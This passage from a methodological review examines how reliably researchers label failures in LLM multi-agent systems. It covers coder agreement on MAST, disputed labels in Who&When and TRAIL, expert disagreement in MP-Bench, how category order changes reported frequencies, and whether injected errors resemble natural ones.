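The paper contains two distributions because a diagram is outdated, but that doesn't explain why the distribution changed. Adding data cannot be the whole reason. In March, every mode in the inter-agent category had at least 2.09% of all labels, and in April one of them had 0.17%. If the researchers had only added labels, the total would have had to grow about twelvefold, and even the October dataset has only 11 times as many traces as the March one. So between March and April they must have changed some labels or replaced some traces, but the published percentages aren't enough to tell which.

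The mix of systems changed as well. The March study drew on five systems and aimed for at least 30 traces from each. In October, 597 of the 1,642 traces came from AG2, mostly on mathematics problems, and 760 came from ChatDev and MetaGPT, which both simulate a software company. AppWorld, HyperAgent and OpenManus contributed 30 each. The systems also fail in different ways. On the same programming tasks, MetaGPT had 60% to 68% fewer failures than ChatDev in the first two categories but 1.56 times as many in verification. Adding more MetaGPT traces would therefore raise the overall share of verification failures even if neither system had changed.

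The drop in verification failures from 31% to 21% is therefore not evidence that agents became better at checking their work. In addition, o1 produced most of the labels behind the March and October percentages, so the human coders' 0.88 agreement score does not apply to them. Researchers who compare their own frequencies with MAST's should at least name the version, and preferably compare results system by system.

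### Agreement in other studies

Li and colleagues also had low agreement at first, with kappas of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 in their pilot. They blamed this mainly on unclear boundaries and inconsistent readings of the finer categories. They revised the codebook and froze it. A second person then trained on separate cases and coded 150 GitHub failures and 80 records from research papers without seeing the earlier labels or any model output. Kappa ranged from 0.61 to 0.79 across the four things they coded, before the researchers resolved any disagreements.

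| What the two people coded | GitHub (150) | Research papers (80) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the failure | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Workflow stage | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Agent capability | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Failure type, out of 65 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

These figures are lower than MAST's 0.88 but are probably better evidence about the codebook, because they cover many more cases and the second coder worked without the first coder's answers. The researchers also had a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, code the full dataset. On the GitHub failure types, the model's agreement with the human labels was 0.81, compared with 0.65 between the two people. However, the first coder's labels may not have been fully independent of the model, because the researchers had used model suggestions to propose candidate labels, so the higher agreement doesn't show that the model codes better than a person.

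The largest human test, in *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), covers 536 failed runs by three multi-agent systems on web tasks. The researchers condensed MAST into four categories: breaking a constraint, repeated or stalled progress, an unresolved problem during execution, and a mismatch between plan, action and outcome. Three people practised on shared examples, then each coded every run independently. They marked all the categories that applied, chose a primary one and identified the earliest point where an intervention could help.

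Fleiss' kappa for the primary category was 0.62. All three coders gave the same complete annotation in 39% of runs, and at least two did so in 79%. A fourth person then reviewed each case and could overrule the others. In 113 of the 536 runs, the final set of categories differed from the combined set that the first three proposed. Trained coders can therefore still disagree a good deal about individual runs, even with only four categories.

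Models do not necessarily agree with each other any better. *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well agents learn from past failures, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to annotate 1,821 runs across six kinds of task. Kappa for the failure mode ranged from 0.23 to 0.64 before a human expert settled the conflicts. The conditions favoured agreement, because both models started from the same rule-based draft and the kappa covers only failures that both considered central to the outcome and placed at roughly the same steps.

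Huang and colleagues attribute the two lowest kappas, 0.23 for the grid-navigation tasks and 0.30 for the text adventures, to more complex lists of failure modes. If complexity means length, their results give little support to this explanation, because those lists have nine and six modes, while the science experiments have 15 modes and a kappa of 0.53. Agreement probably depends more on how clearly the modes differ than on how many there are.

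| Study | Cases | Coders | What they coded | Agreement before resolving disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | 10 traces | Three people who had revised the list | Presence of each mode | 0.88 |
| Li and colleagues | 230 failures | Two people, after training | One of 65 types | 0.65 and 0.72 |
| Luan and colleagues | 536 failed runs | Three people, after training | One primary category out of four | 0.62 |
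| Huang and colleagues | Failures that both models found in 1,821 runs | Two models | One failure mode | 0.23 to 0.64 |

All these figures describe labels that coders gave before they discussed the cases, which is the right time to measure agreement. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three people identified the agent responsible for each failure and the step that caused the run to fail. On their first independent attempt, Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. They then discussed the difficult cases until they all agreed. The discussion may well have improved the final labels, but the final agreement doesn't measure reliability, because the coders had to reach it to finish.

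The two studies that report kappa before and after calibration, MAST and Li et al., both found a large improvement. But in both, the coders gained experience while the codebook improved, and the later cases were different from the earlier ones, so neither study can separate the effect of better definitions from that of better-trained coders. This matters for combining results from several teams, because teams can share a codebook much more easily than hours of discussion.

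### The categories that coders confuse

Repeated or stalled progress was the least reliable category for Luan and colleagues, with a kappa of 0.374. It also accounted for 86 of the 123 category labels that the fourth coder added. The difficulty is probably in judging whether progress has stalled, since a coder can check for repetition by comparing one action with the next. An agent that tries five different search terms has not repeated itself, but a coder still has to judge whether the fifth search brought it any closer to the answer.

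Coders can agree that an agent is repeating itself and still label the failure differently, because some definitions overlap. In the text adventures that Huang and colleagues use, a "loop" means repeating the same action in the same room without progress, and "feedback blindness" means repeating an action after a negative response. An agent that keeps pushing a locked door meets both definitions, but the two modes belong to different classes, one for failures of strategy and the other for failures of operation.

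Coders also struggle to agree when the failure is something an agent didn't do. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts judged whether cooperating agents had properly grounded their shared information, and their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.398. Typical failures were giving incomplete details or assuming that a match was correct without checking it. An omission leaves no event in the trace, so coders have to decide how much checking would have been enough.

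Several of MAST's modes produce much the same symptom. Cemri and colleagues note that when one agent lacks a piece of information, another agent may have withheld it, the first agent may have ignored it, or it may have dropped out of the conversation history. MAST treats these as three separate modes. Cemri and colleagues also found correlations of up to 0.63 between modes and warn that a model judge may be conflating similar ones. The correlations alone can't establish this, since some failures may really occur together.

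Coders often find it harder to agree on where a failure began than on who was responsible. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, agreement was lower for the step than for the agent. In the study by Li and colleagues, the two coders agreed more often on the source of a failure than on its stage, after allowing for chance. That study's codebook assigns a bad choice of tool in a plan to the planning stage and malformed arguments to the execution stage. This works well if the agent writes out a plan, but many agents choose a tool and call it in the same step. A precise rule can help. Luan and colleagues asked three coders for the earliest point in the run where the evidence supported an intervention, and all three chose exactly the same point in 74% of cases.

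Before making any of these choices, a coder has to notice that something went wrong, and most of the kappas above don't measure agreement on that. Li and colleagues had their second coder review 50 steps that contained no failure, but give no agreement figure for them. In *MASIF* (2026), two people audited 45 traces in which a model judge had already marked what the study calls implicit failures. Between them they found 21 more, but only five of those were found by both. If coders overlook different failures to that extent, a high kappa for failure type describes only the cases both coders noticed, and two teams could share a codebook, agree on nearly every label and still report quite different totals.

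## What happens when other people label the same failures

Most of the coders behind the agreement figures so far worked with the people who wrote or adapted the categories. A harder test is whether outsiders would choose the same labels. Researchers have now checked the labels in two datasets, Who&When and TRAIL, and another team had three experts label a new set of runs without requiring them to agree. Most of this work concerns the step at which a run went wrong, not the category of the failure. But the step also affects the category, because schemes such as AgentRx classify a run by what happened at its critical step.

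### One agent and one step per failure

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Each run is labeled with one responsible agent, one decisive step and a written explanation. The tasks are questions from GAIA and AssistantBench, two benchmarks that require web research and tool use. Magentic-One, a team designed by hand, produced 58 of the runs. The other 126 came from teams that a program called CaptainAgent assembled for each question.

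The decisive step is the earliest one that, if corrected, would have made the failed run succeed. The annotators judged this from the logs, so each label is an untested prediction about how a corrected run would have gone.

The instructions were also looser than the definition. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang et al., 2025) reprints a summary of them. Annotators chose the agent that had made the most serious mistake, then marked that agent's first mistake. If no agent had made an obvious mistake, they still had to choose one. If one agent made a small slip that ruined the run and another made a glaring error that did no harm, an annotator could follow the instructions and mark a step that didn't meet the definition.

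The original annotators were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and initially disagreed on about 20% of cases. They settled their differences by discussion, and the dataset records one answer per run.

### Second opinions on Who&When

Ma and colleagues reviewed the labels of 29 Magentic-One runs on GAIA questions. They accepted 15 and judged 14 uncertain. In their case notes, they divide the uncertain labels evenly.

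| Verdict on the original label | Runs |
|---|---|
| Accepted | 15 |
| No clear error at the labelled step | 7 |
| A possible error, but another step or agent is also defensible | 7 |

Nine of the 14 uncertain runs contained several separate attempts at the task, each with its own possible errors. In five, it was unclear which of two agents was at fault. Some runs had both problems. In one of these, the agents had to identify the architects of a Chicago landmark, starting from NASA's online archive of astronomy pictures. The original label is step 32, where the browsing agent did not scroll to the bottom of a page as instructed. The agents then tried again using the archive's calendar. The coordinating agent told the browsing agent to click a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked something unrelated without reporting the problem. Both agents did badly in the second attempt,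 and it isn't obvious why an error in the first should count for more.

The reviewers audited existing labels, and coders who had not seen those labels might have chosen differently. The uncertain labels seem to affect model judges' scores. GPT-5 chose the labelled step 53% of the time in the 15 accepted runs and 7% of the time in the 14 uncertain ones, although the uncertain runs may also be harder.

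Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, dispute a label for a different reason. In a run about television series, the original annotators marked step 4, where the browsing agent returned a page of search results without extracting the details it needed. Bi and colleagues consider this a reasonable intermediate step because the agents were still making progress. They regard a later loop as more decisive. At steps 11 and 15, the browsing agent clicked the same page and got the same screen again, and it kept doing so even after the coordinating agent refined its instructions.

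The loop probably did more damage than the early search. But the run ended when the model provider's content filter crashed the coordinating agent, so correcting either mistake might not have saved it. Bi and colleagues also have a stake in which error is labeled, because their diagnostic tool looks for the one with the greatest effect on the outcome. Who&When generally marks the first mistake, so the tool can lose points when the two differ.

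In November 2026, Wang, Wen and colleagues made a larger comparison in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. They had a separate instance of Anthropic's Claude read each of 88 Who&When runs and find the earliest fault that led to the final failure. They compared its answers with the original labels only afterwards.

| Position of the earliest harmful fault | Runs | Usual reason for the difference |
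|---|---|---|
| At the labelled step | 40 | |
| Before it | 37 | The plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption, and the labelled step acted on it |
| After it | 11 | The agents repaired the labelled error, and a different fault led to the failure |

The two answers agree to within one step in 52 runs. They agree more often on the short CaptainAgent runs (66%) than on the long Magentic-One runs (45%).

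Wang, Wen and colleagues treat only the 11 later faults as real disagreements, because they distinguish a failure's origin from its decisive step. That seems generous to the original labels, since Who&When asks for the earliest decisive mistake, and correcting a wrong assumption when it first entered the plan would often have saved the run too. But some of the differences may be Claude's mistakes, because Claude labeled the failures and the study doesn't report how well people agree with it, though the researchers did check the 11 later cases by hand.

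Ma and colleagues also searched the text of all 184 logs, a check that needs no coder. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, the provider's content filter crashed the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the script running the experiment then printed a final answer that no agent had given. The original annotators blamed an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of the 25. Those labels may still be right, since the other agent may have ruined the run before the crash. But annotators who have to name an agent cannot record a failure in the software around the agents. Even among the 15 labels that Ma and colleagues accepted, five point to the step where the content filter stopped the run.

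### Three experts who did not have to agree

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the idea of a single right answer. It presents MP-Bench, a dataset of 289 runs by the same two kinds of team as in Who&When. The 169 Magentic-One runs average 33 steps, and the 120 CaptainAgent runs average eight.

The researchers hired three experts through the freelance platform Upwork, each with at least five years' experience in AI. Candidates had to explain the task in an interview and then label several test runs, which the researchers checked. Each expert then independently went through every step of all 289 runs, which took about 115 hours each. For each step, the expert decided whether it had caused the failure and, if so, wrote why and what the agent should have done instead. The experts could flag any number of steps,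 and the researchers deliberately gave them no guidance on what counted as a correct strategy.

| Experts who flagged the step | Share of all steps that anyone flagged |
|---|---|
| All three | 16.2% |
| Two | 27.8% |
| One | 56.1% |

More than half of the flagged steps therefore looked like failures to only one expert. The paper also reports that experts disagreed about the failure-inducing step in up to about 60% of cases. This is the highest rate for any pair of experts, and the cases are individual steps rather than runs, almost certainly the steps that at least one expert flagged. When one or two of the three experts flag a step, two of the three pairs disagree about it, so the percentages in the table imply that pairs disagreed on an average of 56% of flagged steps.

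This measure leaves out the steps that none of the experts flagged, on which they all agreed. Suppose the three experts flagged ten steps between them in a run of 30, in the proportions shown in the table. Two of them would then agree on about 81% of all the steps, and kappa would be about 0.36. That agreement is much better than "60% disagreement" suggests, but the kappa is still well below the 0.6 that trained coders exceeded in several studies in the previous section.

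The paper attributes the disagreement to experts' different ideas of a correct strategy. In its example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code, so the two place the failure at different steps. Both labels could be valid, and a majority vote would discard one for no good reason. The explanation is plausible because agents can often reach the same goal by several routes, and the user's question rarely specifies one.

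The percentages alone do not establish this explanation, because an expert may also overlook an error or flag minor flaws that a colleague ignores. The experts' written reasons could help distinguish these possibilities. If two experts describe incompatible ideal actions, they probably disagree about strategy, but if one reads the other's reason and accepts it, that expert had probably missed something. However, In and colleagues used a model to merge the reasons for each step into a single explanation. They also treat variation between repeated answers from the same model as evidence that several views are valid, which is weak evidence because random sampling produces varied answers even to questions with one correct answer.

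They also argue that models did badly on Who&When mainly because it accepts only one answer. Models did rank the steps in MP-Bench far better than chance, but MP-Bench had changed the scoring method as well as the labels. Ma and colleagues kept Who&When's labels, but numbered the steps in the log and reminded the model of the annotators' instructions. GPT-4o's accuracy in finding the labeled step rose from 6% to 24% on the Magentic-One runs, so at least some of the poor performance came from how researchers had presented the task.

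*Seeing the Whole Elephant* handles disagreement in nearly the opposite way. Its three coders had to agree on a single step for each run; their first-round alpha for the step was 0.64. They also had a rule for mistakes that a later agent could still correct. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier meant to catch such errors lets it through, the coders label the verifier's step.

The coders also saw the instructions and messages that each agent had received, which the Who&When logs omit. According to the same study, at least 21% of the Who&When failures cannot be reliably attributed by developers who see only the outputs. More complete logs would remove some of that uncertainty, whatever rule the coders followed.

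The contrast with MP-Bench suggests that clear rules help coders agree, but it isn't a controlled comparison, because the runs, the coders and the measures of agreement all differ. Because the coders settled their disagreements by consensus, the final labels are unanimous for all 220 runs in the dataset and no longer show which runs they had disputed.

### Inconsistent labels in TRAIL

Some disagreements are easier to resolve. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) examined the labels in TRAIL, which ties each error to a place in the trace. In one run, an agent repeatedly called a page-scrolling tool with invalid arguments, and the calls failed. The annotators attached the error to the tool call for steps 4 and 5, but for steps 6 and 7 they attached it to the model output that had produced the arguments.

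The category was a formatting error every time, so this inconsistency doesn't change the count of formatting errors. It does affect how model judges are scored, because a judge that consistently pointed to the model output would be marked wrong on two of the four steps. A one-line rule would fix this, such as having annotators always mark the place where the bad arguments first appear.

Madvil and colleagues also found a label that seems plainly wrong. The annotator wrote that the agent had wasted resources by repeating a search with an empty query, but the trace shows two different queries, neither empty. The tool had rejected the first as too specific, and the agent sensibly tried a more general one. Madvil and colleagues, who work at the company Deepchecks, give an example of each kind of problem but do not estimate how many of TRAIL's 841 labels each kind affects.

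### When either of two changes would have saved the run

The TRAIL examples support the view that disagreement comes mostly from labeling mistakes, which better rules and more careful reading would remove. So do the Who&When labels that point to an error the agents later repaired. But careful coders with complete logs could still disagree about some failures, because different corrections would each have prevented them.

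Suppose a customer returns an item to an online shop, and the receipt says $130. Three agents handle the refund:

1. The reading agent misreads the receipt and reports $180.
2. The checking agent, whose job is to compare the amount with the receipt, approves it without opening the receipt.
3. The payment agent refunds $180.

The refund would have been right if the reading agent had read the receipt correctly or if the checking agent had opened it. Nothing else in the trace could show which mistake was the "real" cause, so the label depends on the rule for assigning it.

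| Source of the rule | What the coder looks for | Step in the refund run |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When | The earliest step whose correction would have saved the run | 1 |
| Wang, Wen and colleagues | The earliest fault that led to the failure | 1 |
| *Seeing the Whole Elephant* | The step at which the agent responsible for catching the mistake fails to do so | 2 |
| MP-Bench | Any step that the expert considers failure-inducing | 1, 2 or both |

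An MP-Bench expert might also flag step 3, arguing that an agent should ask the owner before paying out more than $150. Another expert might think the payment agent was right to rely on the check. The owner could settle this disagreement about strategy by stating a policy, but a policy of that kind would not settle the choice between steps 1 and 2.

A rule can get coders to choose the same step consistently, but correcting the other step would have worked just as well. The choice of rule also determines the category, since step 1 is a misreading and step 2 is a failure of verification. Two teams using different rules could code 100 runs like this one without error, and one would report 100 misreadings while the other reported 100 verification failures.

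Ma and colleagues provide some experimental evidence that such runs exist. They edited the agents' messages or plans at suspected points of failure and restarted the runs from there. They report that several distinct changes could each repair the same failed task. Agents sometimes succeed on a second try by luck, so they ran each edited version three times and counted a suspected cause as validated only if at least two runs succeeded.

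Tests of this kind are often inconclusive, though. Ma and colleagues tested 99 suspected causes on new runs of the GAIA tasks from Who&When. They validated 16%, partially validated 5% and refuted 21%. The other 58% were inconclusive, often because the agents did not carry out the edited instruction.

A run can also have no decisive step. If the payment agent had also sent the $180 to the wrong customer, correcting only the amount or only the recipient would not have saved the refund. Wang, Wen and colleagues recorded a second, independent fault in 34 of the 95 failed runs they coded, which included seven from MAD. In eight of the 34, the second fault was in the software around the agents. Where either fault alone was enough to ruin the run, no single correction would have worked, yet Who&When still requires the annotator to name one step.

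The two kinds of disagreement were equally common in the review by Ma and colleagues. In seven of the 14 uncertain runs they saw no clear error at the labelled step, and in the other seven the label was one of several defensible choices. Although this is one team's reading of a small sample, it suggests that better rules would help a good deal but leave many disputes unresolved.

MP-Bench keeps the alternatives by ranking steps according to how many experts flagged them. This gives developers a sensible order for investigating the steps, but a step that only one expert flagged gets the same low rank whether the expert was mistaken or noticed a correction that the others missed. If datasets preserved each coder's proposed correction separately, researchers could tell these cases apart more easily by rerunning the agents with each correction to see which worked.

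## How the labelling procedure changes the reported frequencies

Studies whose coders agree about every failure can still report different frequencies if they count those failures differently. The counting method matters most when a failure fits several categories and the study allows only one.

Suppose a program has to sort ten failures into categories A and B. Three fit only A, two fit only B, and five fit both. The program tests the categories in a fixed order and stops at the first match. If it tests A first, A gets eight of the ten failures, or 80%. If it tests B first, B gets seven and A gets three, or 30%. A's share changes by 50 percentage points because half the failures fit both categories. A study that allowed two labels per failure would report that 80% fit A and 70% fit B, regardless of the order.

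### A study in which half of the failures fit several categories

Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, found an effect of this size in real data. The study concerns language models solving school mathematics problems, not agents. Twelve models answered 22 variations of eight problems, in a total of eleven languages. Removing 60 records with technical errors left 2,316 answers, of which 1,546 were wrong.

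One model judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, assessed every answer, including its own. Its input was the question, the correct answer and the answering model's working. It checked separately for three kinds of failure, and for each one it either quoted the passage that showed the failure or wrote "none".

| Category | Definition |
|---|---|
| Compositional Collapse | The model notices a required part of the problem, then drops or misapplies it |
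| Reasoning Drift | The early steps are right, but a later error spreads through the rest |
| Format Instability | The answer breaks a required format (relevant to one set of problems only) |
| Mismodeling | The judge found no evidence of the other three |

A program then gave each failure a single label, testing for Collapse first. Collapse was the most common category for all twelve models.

The definitions of Collapse and Drift almost guarantee some overlap. If a model states that a rate changes partway through a problem and later leaves out the change, it has both dropped something it stated earlier and made a late error after correct early steps. The judge found evidence for more than one category in 775 of the 1,546 failures (50.1%), and 761 of those combined Collapse with Drift.

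Beesetty reran the program on the same evidence with the tests in every order that could make a difference. There are six, because Mismodeling only collects what is left over. The two most extreme give these shares:

| Order of the tests | Collapse | Drift | Mismodeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse, Format, Drift | 76.4% | 14.9% | 8.5% |
| Drift, Format, Collapse | 26.4% | 64.7% | 8.5% |

Collapse is the most common category in three of the six orders and Drift in the other three. Testing Drift before Collapse changes the most common category for eleven of the twelve models.

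The order also affects how the models compare. With Collapse first, Claude Sonnet 5 has the second-lowest Collapse share (62.5%) and Neural-Chat-7b, a much weaker model, has the highest (90.2%). With Drift first, Claude Sonnet 5 has the highest Collapse share (51.6%) and Neural-Chat-7b has 26% at most. This happens because the judge found several categories in 72.3% of Neural-Chat-7b's failures but in only 10.9% of Claude Sonnet 5's. Claude Sonnet 5's failures may be more clear-cut, or it may have read its own work more favourably, since it was judging itself.

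Beesetty withdrew the claim that Collapse dominates and instead reports the share of failures that show any evidence of it, from 50.0% to 90.2% depending on the model. The order of the tests does not affect these figures, but they still depend on whether the judge recognises Collapse correctly.

### Agreement on the answer but not on the category

To check the judge, Beesetty had native speakers of all eleven languages, one per language, assess 179 of the answers. They decided whether each answer was right and, if it was wrong, whether the model had picked up on an important detail and later lost or misapplied it. They did not see the category's name or the judge's verdict. A second group of native speakers later assessed the 142 answers the first group had judged wrong.

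| Who is compared | Question | Answers | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and first group | Is the answer right? | 178 | 0.932 |
| Judge and first group | Is it Collapse? | 142 | 0.093 |
| First and second groups | Is it Collapse? | 121 | 0.659 |
| Judge and second group | Is it Collapse? | 106 | 0.147 |
| Judge with the speakers' instructions, and second group | Is it Collapse? | 106 | 0.636 |

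The 0.093 is close to chance, since the judge and the first group agreed on 51% of the answers and chance alone would have produced 46%. The two groups of people agreed with each other reasonably well, at 0.659, which suggests that Collapse is not too vague for people to apply. Without the second group, a reader could easily have concluded that it was. The 0.659 leaves out 21 answers that the second group marked "unclear". Counting all of those as "no" gives 0.650, and counting them as "yes" gives 0.467.

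Beesetty then gave the same judge the instructions that the speakers had received, and its kappa with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636. Its new labels agreed with its own earlier ones at only 0.197. The two sets of instructions differed in four ways:

- The original definition of Collapse included details that the model had invented as well as ones it had noticed.
- The original instructions asked the judge to search every answer for every kind of failure, while the speakers answered one yes-or-no question.
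- Only the speakers had an example.
- The original instructions told the judge to assess the working against the correct answer.

The experiment changed all four together, so it can't show which mattered most. It also doesn't show that the speakers were right, because both groups and the rerun judge had the same example and may have agreed because they all took the same narrow reading from it.

Checking the judge against another model would have been misleading. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro was given the judge's original instructions, its agreement with the judge on the 121 answers was 0.333, but its agreement with the two groups of speakers was only 0.064 and 0.090. Two models with the same instructions can share an interpretation that people would not reach.

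### A translation error counted as a reasoning failure

The judge labelled 66.2% of the 142 answers as Collapse, 1.81 times the 36.6% that the first group of speakers labelled that way. Beesetty traced much of the excess to two versions of one problem, in which a man's dogs each have "13 puppies with spots". The Bengali and Chinese translations left out the spots. In one version, the official answer is 89% because it counts the man's 702 puppies as spotted, but the translated text supports 11%. None of the twelve models got either version right in either language.

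Most of the models had solved the problem correctly. Yet the judge recorded Collapse in 27 of the 32 Bengali and Chinese answers that people reviewed, while one group of speakers recorded it in four and the other in eight. One speaker volunteered that the model had treated the puppies as unspotted because the text did not mention spots.

Excluding this problem in every language reduces the judge's excess from 1.81 times to 1.17 times, but raises kappa only to 0.180. So the problem explains most of the difference in overall rates but little of the disagreement about individual answers. Agent benchmarks can contain similar defects. In Who&When, annotators had to blame an agent even in runs that a content filter had crashed.

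Beesetty proposes four checks before anyone compares failure rates across models:

1. Reverse the order of the tests and see whether the most common category changes.
2. Report how many failures fit more than one category.
3. Have people label a sample that includes the hard cases.
4. If a judge uses a category much more often than people do, find the cases responsible before reporting a bias.

The first two take almost no extra work when the judge has already recorded evidence for each category separately. The third needs care because the first cases to come back may not be representative. Beesetty's early results, for example, came from the six languages in which the models did best, and showed almost no gap between the judge's overall rate and the speakers'.

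### How far the result applies to agents

The arithmetic applies to any study that gives each failure one label from overlapping categories. The 50.1% figure can't be applied to other studies, because it comes from one judge, eight basic problems and two closely related definitions. Beesetty treats the wider lesson as a hypothesis for other taxonomies. Overlap could well be greater in agent runs, which have many more steps where something can go wrong, but this is a guess. Wang, Wen and colleagues found a second, independent fault in more than a third of the failed runs they coded.

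MAST avoids the order effect by recording a yes or no for every mode. In *RECLAIM* (2026), which tests whether agents can reproduce the claims of machine learning papers, a language model instead gives each run one primary failure mode, the "dominant" one if there are several. Across four agents, 46 runs are labelled as running the wrong experiment and 63 as a reimplementation whose result the agent did not check, though an agent could easily do both in the same run. *RECLAIM* has no fixed order to reverse, so a reader would need the secondary labels to find out how much the totals depend on how the model picks the dominant mode.

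In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) rewrote a set of tools in up to 32 equivalent forms, for example by merging many tools into one, and gave eleven models the same 2,748 tasks. A program then checked each failed run against the rules for seven failure modes in order and assigned it the first mode whose rule matched.

| Order | Mode | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Livelock | The run reaches the limit on turns |
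| 2 | Transaction handle | The agent breaks the procedure for opening, writing and committing a transaction |
| 3 | Rejected and stuck | The environment rejects a call, and the agent completes too few actions |
| 4 | Wrong class | The agent uses a tool from the wrong group |
| 5 | Under-execution | The agent completes too few actions, with no rejected call |
| 6 | Over-execution | The agent completes too many actions |
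| 7 | Wrong arguments | The agent takes the required actions with a wrong value |

An agent that keeps making rejected calls until it runs out of turns fits both the first and third rules, and the program records livelock. If the agent gives up one turn earlier, the program records "rejected and stuck". Liu, Tan and colleagues report that merging all the tools mostly produces "rejected and stuck", but that Gemma-4-12B livelocks on any merged tool. Some of that contrast may come from how long each model keeps trying rather than from what it got wrong.

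In an audit of the labels on 150 failed runs, three language models chose among the seven modes without seeing the program's label, the name of the model that had failed, or the technical flags that some rules use. At least two of them agreed on 88% of the runs. That is less impressive than it sounds, because at least two of three coders picking at random from five modes would agree 52% of the time.

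None of the three models chose "transaction handle" or "rejected and stuck", although the program had put 45 of the 150 runs in those modes. When the program had chosen one of the other five modes and a majority of the models agreed on a label, that label matched the program's in 77% of cases. The majority label therefore matched the program's in only about half of all 150 runs.

The two unused modes may still be valid, because their rules depend on flags that the audit removed. But the audit shows that a coder with an ordinary trace may be unable to reproduce them. Liu, Tan and colleagues conclude that the labels are suitable for comparing overall distributions but not for interpreting single runs. However, errors cancel out in a distribution only if they go in different directions. If coders without the flags move 30% of the cases into other modes, the distribution changes too.

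How strictly the environment treats malformed calls affects the number of reported failures too. Liu, Tan and colleagues also ran the tasks in an environment that carried out such calls whenever their meaning was clear, instead of rejecting them. When all tools were merged into one, this change raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's success rate by 69 points. Most of the runs that newly succeeded had been "rejected and stuck" in the strict environment.

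### Injecting an error so that the cause is known

None of these studies had a known cause of failure to compare the labels with, but researchers can create one by injecting an error. For *Who&When Pro*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) replayed successful runs exactly up to a chosen step, injected an error there and let the agent continue. They produced 12,326 failed runs from 26 benchmarks, compared with 184 in the original Who&When.

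*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the test for a decisive error as correcting the step, rerunning the system from there and seeing whether it succeeds. For a natural failure, researchers have to carry out that rerun, and few studies do. With an injected error, the corrected run already exists, because it is the successful run into which the researchers inserted the error.

Agents can behave differently on each attempt, so a run might fail after the injection for another reason. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis: Automated Error Generation and Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, reduce this risk by fixing the random seed and removing random sampling from the original runs. They then either alter what an agent reads or replace what it writes. (Their project is unrelated to the Aegis taxonomy of Song, Su and colleagues.)

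When the cause of a failure is known, researchers can measure a judge's accuracy as well as its agreement with people. *VERSE* (2026), a system that improves the software around an agent, includes a model that diagnoses failures. On 1,354 runs, each with one injected fault, the model's first choice of fault type was right 62.0% of the time. It named the exact step in 36.9% of runs and came within one step in 57.3%.

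Most of the near misses came from two types of fault. When the injected fault was finishing too early, the model never named the exact step but was always within one step of it. That looks more like a disagreement about which message counts as the end than a failed diagnosis. So even when the cause is known, labellers need a rule for which step to label.

### Whether injected errors resemble natural ones

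Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that many injected errors are easy to recognise without understanding the run. They trained a simple classifier on word frequencies and gave it one step at a time, so it could not use the steps before or after. Only two of the eight text systems in *Who&When Pro* record the agent's reasoning: ALFAgent, which plays text games, and smolagents. From this written reasoning alone, the classifier found the injected step in all 311 ALFAgent runs and in 95.2% of the smolagents runs. GPT-4.1, which was given whole ALFAgent runs, found the step in 58.8% of them.

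The injection left a second clue in ALFAgent. In 310 of the 311 runs, the written reasoning stopped right after the injected error. Xu and Gao trained small models on these runs, and the models scored almost 100%. When the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 points. The score of GPT-4.1, which had not been trained on the benchmark, fell by about four.

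These results weaken the claim that a high score on such data shows skill at diagnosis, but they do not prove that the injected errors are unrealistic. As Xu and Gao acknowledge, a step may state its mistake so plainly that a careful reader needs no context. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs of *Who&When Pro* because systems already find nearly all the errors in them, and some of that success may come from clues of this kind.

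AFTraj, a dataset with both kinds of failure, allows a more direct comparison. Xu and Gao used it to measure how often two methods found the right step.

| Method | Injected failures (108) | Natural failures (55) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word classifier, one step at a time | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4.1, reading every step so far | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |

The two methods tie overall only because about two thirds of the failures are injected. But every coding failure in the test is injected and most agentic failures are natural, so part of the contrast between injected and natural failures may come from the kind of task. Among the agentic failures, the classifier's advantage on injected errors falls from 46 points to 12.5, and the sample is too small to rule out no difference. In a larger set of 468 agentic failures, the wording of a step helped a classifier find injected errors but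 not natural ones.

Injected failures also differ from natural ones in ways that better wording would not fix. The faults are injected into runs that originally succeeded, so the agent can do those tasks, whereas natural failures presumably come more often from tasks that are too hard for it. Most injected runs also contain one deliberate fault, while natural runs often have several faults.

Injected errors can match natural ones closely when the task is narrow. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) took 100 wrong multiplications by a model and drew 10,000 artificial errors for each from the same starting point. The artificial errors included nearly all of the model's own mistakes. An agent on the open web can go wrong in far more ways, too many to list in advance. For agents, *CatchBench* (2026) sensibly injects only faults that correspond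 to documented failures, has people check a sample, and tests whether a simple detector can spot traces of the injection itself.

*Auditing the Audit* (2026) notes that fault injection "presupposes you already know which faults to inject". The researchers choose the types and how often to inject each one, so each type's share of the resulting failures can't show how common it is in practice.

Researchers can use injected errors to correct a judge's counts of natural ones only if the judge misses the same share of both. If a judge finds only half of the injected planning errors, for instance, doubling its count of natural planning errors assumes that it also misses half of those. The AFTraj classifier's drop from 65.7% to 20.0% shows how badly this assumption can fail.

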